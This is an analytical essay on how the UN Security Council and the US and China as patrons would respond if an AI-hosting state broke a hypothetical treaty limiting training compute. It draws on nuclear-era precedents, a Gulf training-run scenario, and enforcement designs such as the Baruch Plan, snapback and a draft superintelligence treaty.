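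A state that hosts a foreign military base has more of the power in the relationship. The Philippines ended the American lease on Subic Bay in 1991, and the US Navy left the following year with its ships and much of its equipment. A company could not easily remove tens of thousands of chips from a data centre if the government that controls the roads and the power supply objected. With a data centre, each side could therefore do the other serious damage.

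China can withhold much less from host states than the United States can. In Southeast Asia it can withdraw customers, loans and investment, and use its wider trade as pressure, but the United States controls the supply of the chips that Chinese companies went there to rent. Even if China protected Malaysia in the Security Council, it could not guarantee that Malaysia's data centres would receive more servers.

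### What the patrons would lose

The United States would lose very little compute if the Abu Dhabi campus closed today, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and the campus's first 200 megawatts are only now due to start. The loss would be serious if it closed after reaching 5 gigawatts, but American companies could still move much of the work home if they had enough electricity there.

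Gulf money gives the United States a larger stake. The Emirates have promised to finance data centres in America, and OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and state investors. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Unlike Israel, which has mostly received money from the United States, the Gulf hosts supply it. Sanctions that froze Emirati state assets could hurt American AI companies at home, even if every chip in Abu Dhabi kept running. The nearest precedent is South Africa, where Western firms had investments to protect, though there the money came from the patrons. The United States could also lose a military base and arms sales in the Emirates.

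Losing foreign compute would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI put smuggled chips alone at about a third of the total through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The two estimates use different methods, so subtracting one from the other does not give the rented share. Chinese companies could not easily replace rented compute at home, because American rules bar the best chips from China. This dependence may shrink as Huawei increases production. In the year to April 2026, Huawei became the leading source of AI compute in China by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

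The November rule shows that the United States will restrict AI hosts and give up chip sales when it thinks its own security is at risk. The rule exempted American-owned data centres in the same five countries, much as Russia and China exempted their own railways and power plants from the sanctions they approved against North Korea.

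## How a violation by an AI-hosting state would be handled

No international AI agreement with enforcement powers is in force, so we can only infer from other cases how the Security Council would treat a host state that broke one. Chatham House, a London research institute, considers enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to bind an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine its training methods or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

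### What the Council has done on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. The United Arab Emirates, then an elected member, and Albania hosted an informal meeting on AI and disinformation in December 2023. In October 2024 the Council promised in a presidential statement to consider scientific advances more systematically. Some members wanted the Council to anticipate threats from new technology, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised bodies.

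The American position then hardened. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that the United States had taken a different tone as host less than a year earlier. Russia argued that the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere.

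On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the danger that people lose control of it (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The French foreign minister wanted states to write common rules within the UN (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Two months later, in another Council debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent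 oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The Council has not set up any body or procedure to act on these debates. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that a dedicated AI body would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist, and that the Council has done little to work out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. The Council must make a determination under that article before it can order sanctions.

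### A hypothetical case: a forbidden training run in the Gulf

Suppose the United States, China and most other states have joined an agreement limiting how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. An agency built like the IAEA inspects data centres, and its board can refer violations to the Security Council by majority vote. Inspectors examine a cluster of 100,000 chips in an imaginary Gulf state that hosts American data centres, and find that a local state-owned company has trained a model using far more computation than the agreement allows.

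The limit comes from a published draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is slightly below the computation used to train strong models of mid-2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

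The length of a run follows from the size of the cluster:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Scher and colleagues rate Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10¹⁵. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in just under seven hours and 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

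| H100 chips | Time to 10²² (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ (ban begins) | Time to 10²⁶ (100 times the ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A single host could soon own a cluster of the largest size. If Stargate UAE runs as many chips per megawatt as Saudi Arabia plans to, its first 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100.

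The Council has never acted within seven hours on anything comparable. The last column of the next table shows how many 10²⁴ runs the imaginary cluster could complete, one after another, before the Council responded.

| Event | Council's response | Delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 2006 | First sanctions | 5 days | 17 |
| North Korea's sixth test, 2017 | Oil cap and textile ban | 8 days | 27 |
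| IAEA refers Syria, 2011 | Closed briefing, no action | 5 weeks | 120 |
| IAEA refers North Korea, 1993 | Request without a penalty | 6 weeks | 140 |
| IAEA refers Iran, 2006 | First sanctions | Over 10 months | 1,100 |

In the two fastest cases, both of North Korea's patrons wanted the Council to act, so even with American consent the Council would almost certainly be too late to interrupt the training run. It could only deal with the result, for example by ordering the host to delete the model, surrender chips or accept more inspectors. But the host could copy the model's weights, which are a computer file, before any inspector arrived.

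Even if the Council acted too slowly to stop one training run, it could still prevent later ones, because a serious AI project consists of many runs and a host needs months or years to obtain the chips and build the site. The prospect of losing future chips might also deter a host from starting. Both effects depend on whether the host expects its patron to block the penalties.

### The referral, step by step

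The United States could not veto a referral by the agency's board, just as Russia and China could not veto the IAEA board's referral of Syria. But it could dispute the evidence. The host might say that the chips were running a finished model rather than training a new one, or that inspectors had miscounted operations done in a less precise number format. Scher and colleagues try to prevent the second dispute by counting either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Resolving the first would depend on logs that the host's own company keeps. If the inspectors used a phrase like "very likely", as the IAEA did in its report on Syria, undecided governments would have a reason to abstain.

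Once the case reached the Council, nine members could put it on the agenda even if the United States objected. The Council has discussed AI governance too often for the United States to keep the case out by repeating that the subject is not a matter for international bodies.

The drafting of the resolution would matter more. An effective resolution would call the run a threat to the peace, ban chip sales to the host, freeze the company's assets and order it to delete the model. If American diplomats signaled that they could not accept this, the sponsors would probably cut the text down to a request for cooperation. They may start by weakening the phrase "threat to the peace", since a fight over a single word in the South African resolutions kept apartheid outside Chapter VII for years. If the text called the run only "regrettable" or "of concern", the Council would have no basis for sanctions.

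Council members may not even draft a resolution. No member is known to have proposed measures against the United Arab Emirates over Sudan, and members would be similarly reluctant to act against a rich host that invests in many countries and mediates in their wars. Small states might also worry about losing their own access to American AI.

If a draft resolution came to a vote, the record suggests that the United States would abstain if the draft only condemned the violation and veto it if it imposed penalties. The United States accepted condemnation of Israel's raid on Osirak but vetoed measures over the Golan Heights. It could also offer to let the Council consider sanctions after a second violation, and then veto them.

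Even if the United States let mild sanctions through, it could still block listings and experts in the sanctions committee, or insist on an exemption for sites that American companies operate. It would have a respectable reason for keeping experts out of those sites, because they might see trade secrets and perhaps the work of military customers. China gives a similar reason for refusing access to its own models. A panel could protect secrets by examining only records of chip use, but an American government that wanted no panel could reject that solution.

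### If the facts were different

The case changes most if an American company ran the job. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state must prevent forbidden runs by anyone "within its jurisdiction". The host would be responsible because the chips were on its territory, and the United States arguably would be too because the company was American, so each could blame the other. In the Council, the United States would be protecting itself as well as a client and would have no duty to abstain on a decision under Chapter VII, so it would almost certainly veto any binding measure.

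The same facts would give the American government its most direct means of stopping the violation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government had two of the most capable American models taken offline worldwide for 18 days. A government that can do that could order an American company to halt a training run abroad, without asking the host or the Council. But it might prefer to let the company finish if the model was useful.

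The United States would have least reason to protect the host if the local company had hidden the run from the Americans who helped to operate the site. It could withhold new chips, models and engineers, much as it threatened to withhold fuel and protection from South Korea and Taiwan over their secret weapons work. It might even welcome a Council resolution, as China and Russia did after North Korea's first nuclear test, because other states would then have to apply the penalties too. The host would still have some leverage. Its installed chips would keep working, it could threaten to close an American base, and it would need American models less if it had a good one of its own.

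If China were the patron, the violation would probably occur in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent clusters of American chips. China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so a veto would be diplomatically awkward. It has also cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. It might therefore try to weaken the draft in private, or abstain if Russia was willing to veto. Russia would have little at stake in a Malaysian data centre, though it shares China's dislike of sanctions. If a large Chinese company had run the job, I would not expect China's preference for UN oversight to outweigh its interest in the company.

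A Chinese veto would protect a host state less than an American veto would protect one in the Gulf, because the United States could still cut off chip supplies to the state China was shielding. China could only stop the Security Council from requiring other states to do the same.

If the United States and China both had companies in a host that serves both powers, such as Malaysia, each would have a reason to avoid sanctions on the whole country, but also a reason to expose the other's company. If a Chinese tenant had committed the violation, the United States could propose sanctions on the tenant but not on Malaysia. China would veto them, and Malaysia would probably lose chips anyway under American export rules.

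China and the United States could instead settle the matter between themselves. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed, after a summit in September 2026, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This is much less than an agreement on violations, but it suggests that both see some use in discussing AI problems without the other 13 members of the Council.

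### Would the United States protect the host or discipline it?

The best reason to expect protection is that the patron may partly own the site. Russia defended Assad's government even though it owned little of what sanctions would have damaged. In the Gulf, a ban on chips or a freeze on state assets would hurt American chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers that rely on Gulf investment. Western governments protected this sort of interest in South Africa. The United States would also have a military base and arms sales to consider.

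Current American policy supports the same conclusion. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with vetoes can shield allies from referral and sanctions under the nuclear rules, and recommends that AI governance include safeguards against this.

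However, Trump's position is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hypothetical agreement would exist only if an American government had decided that forbidden runs were dangerous enough to justify inspections at home. That government would be unlikely to ignore a forbidden run by a client. The recognised nuclear powers share an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and a country with more than 70 per cent of the world's new AI compute would have a similar interest in keeping a small partner from training powerful models outside its control. Disciplining the host would also do the United States fairly little harm for now, since American companies have nearly all their compute elsewhere.

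But governments change, and a president who inherited an AI agreement might not feel responsible for responding to a violation. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal less than three years after concluding it.

I think the US response would depend less on how much Americans have invested in the host than on what their government believes about the training run. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run above 10²⁴ operations may not be dangerous. That threshold is a proxy for danger, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. If the finished model were ordinary, American diplomats could call the violation a technicality and protect the host with a fairly clear conscience. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon, they would have much more reason to act against the host.

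A permanent member can also discipline a client while protecting it. The United States could veto sanctions and, in the same week, tell the host that it would get no more chips until the violation stopped. This seems to me the most likely outcome when a local company is at fault. It might end the violation, but the other parties would have no way to check. Other governments could confirm that Taiwan had shut its reactor, but they could not confirm that a host had deleted every copy of a model or that the United States had not kept one. China would have good reason to suspect that the United States had kept a copy.

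### Rerunning the case with the Baruch Plan

The idea of removing the veto from such cases is nearly as old as the Council. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. He wanted punishment to be certain for states that broke the rules, and said "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

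The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the plan's main ideas in December 1946 by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft that would have approved the commission's reports.

Under Baruch's rule, nine votes would be enough to impose sanctions on the hypothetical Gulf host, and an American vote against them would count like any other. The hidden veto would also lose most of its force, because sponsors would no longer have to write a text the United States could accept.

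The rule would be hard to make binding. If the permanent members merely promised in an AI treaty not to use their vetoes, a veto cast in breach of that promise would still defeat a draft resolution, because the Charter would be unchanged. Resolution 2397 did not stop China and Russia from vetoing further sanctions on North Korea. Only an amendment to the Charter, which every permanent member would have to ratify, would take the power away.

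Even an amended Charter would leave the United States some room to shield a client state. The bar would apply to violators, so American diplomats would concentrate on keeping the agency from finding a violation. They could also persuade six other members not to vote for the sanctions, which would leave the draft one vote short. That would not be hard if the client were a Gulf state with money and friends. And if the sanctions passed, the Council would have no practical way to make the United States apply them.

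In 1946 most UN members leaned towards the United States, so by accepting Baruch's rule the Soviet Union would have let its rival's friends decide whether to punish it. Any permanent member that expected to be outvoted today would have the same objection, and would probably refuse to join an agreement with such a rule. The United States knows the risk, because it has often stood alone in the Council over Israel.

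### Rerunning it with snapback

A rule like the one in the Iran deal would restore suspended sanctions unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, so the United States could bring them back by vetoing that resolution. The Council already had six resolutions on Iran to restore, but it has no sanctions on AI hosts, so it would have to adopt some in advance and suspend them until someone complained. It could, for example, ban the supply of advanced chips to any state that a participant accused of a forbidden run.

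In the Gulf case, China could then notify the Council, and the chip ban would take effect after 30 days despite American objections. The United States would be reluctant to sign, because China could cut off America's largest partners abroad whether or not its accusation was true. The United States might accept the arrangement if China took the same risk with its own hosts. The drafters could also require the agency to confirm a violation before the 30 days began, although that would give the patron another decision to contest.

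The 30-day period is also too long. The hypothetical cluster needs only 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it could start on the day of the notification and finish before the ban applied. A period of a few days would help, but it would leave the host little time to answer a false charge.

After the sanctions returned, the United States could obstruct the committee and its experts, as Russia and China have done over Iran, unless the drafters had appointed the experts in advance.

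The drafters would have much more trouble with chip supply. Western governments and banks can apply the sanctions on Iran without Russian or Chinese help, but a chip embargo on an American client would depend on American companies, which sell most of the chips. Taiwan, where nearly all of them are packaged, relies on American protection and is unlikely to defy Washington for the Council. If the client were China's, the United States would willingly enforce the ban. Snapback would therefore be far stronger against China's clients than against American ones, which gives China another reason to hesitate before agreeing to it.

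### Rerunning it outside the Council

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, propose an agreement that would mostly bypass the Security Council. The agreement would have its own Executive Council, with the United States and China as the first members. A technical body would keep track of chips and inspect data centres.

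The strongest part of the draft applies before a training run begins. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the United States could not clear a client's declared run without China's consent. A permanent member that disagrees in the UN Security Council can stop enforcement, whereas under the draft either country could stop the training by refusing approval.

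The imaginary Gulf company declared nothing, so its case would go through the procedure for disputes:

1. A government that suspects a violation notifies the host, which must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
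3. If the Executive Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours.
4. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the host to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

These deadlines are very short by diplomatic standards, yet the cluster could pass 10²⁴ operations five times before the host had to acknowledge the complaint. The larger weakness is that the inspection and the finding both need consensus. Because there are only two members, the United States could block the inspection or the finding alone, and it would have just one other government to face. The host could also delay the inspection, because it must approve the inspectors.

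If the Executive Council is deadlocked, the draft lets any party act alone on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be making such an attempt. Except in emergencies, governments are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, they may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. They need no prior vote, so the United States could not veto the action.

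The draft removes the patron's vote but not its military protection, which could still deter a strike. The real counterpart of the hypothetical site is close to an air base that American troops use. A Chinese strike there would risk war with the United States, and China seems very unlikely to take that risk over one training run unless it thought the model directly threatened its survival. A strike on a host without a powerful ally would be much easier to contemplate.

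Scher and colleagues would reply that their agreement assumes governments that have come to see superintelligence as a danger to everyone. A United States that believed this would want to stop the run itself and would not defend the site. That is a fair reply, but enforcement rules matter most when one of the main governments has doubts. If all of them could be relied on to see the danger, the Security Council might work as well.

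The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a breach of the Charter. Parties to the AI agreement would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but this would not bind states outside it. The Executive Council is meant to review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

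Trade measures are the more realistic form of action outside the Council. China, Europe and others could restrict business with the host without anyone's permission, as Western governments did with South Africa in the 1980s. But only the United States could quickly deprive a Gulf host of chips.

Scher and colleagues mention a way to reduce this dependence, though they leave it out of their draft. Manufacturers could build chips with locks that shut them down unless several governments regularly approve their use. The host's chips would then stop unless both China and the United States agreed to renew their licences. UN panels also expire when one permanent member vetoes their renewal, but here the refusal would hurt the violator. The United States could still obstruct the scheme by keeping older chips in use or by declining to require the locks. The hardware does not exist yet, and Scher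 and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state.
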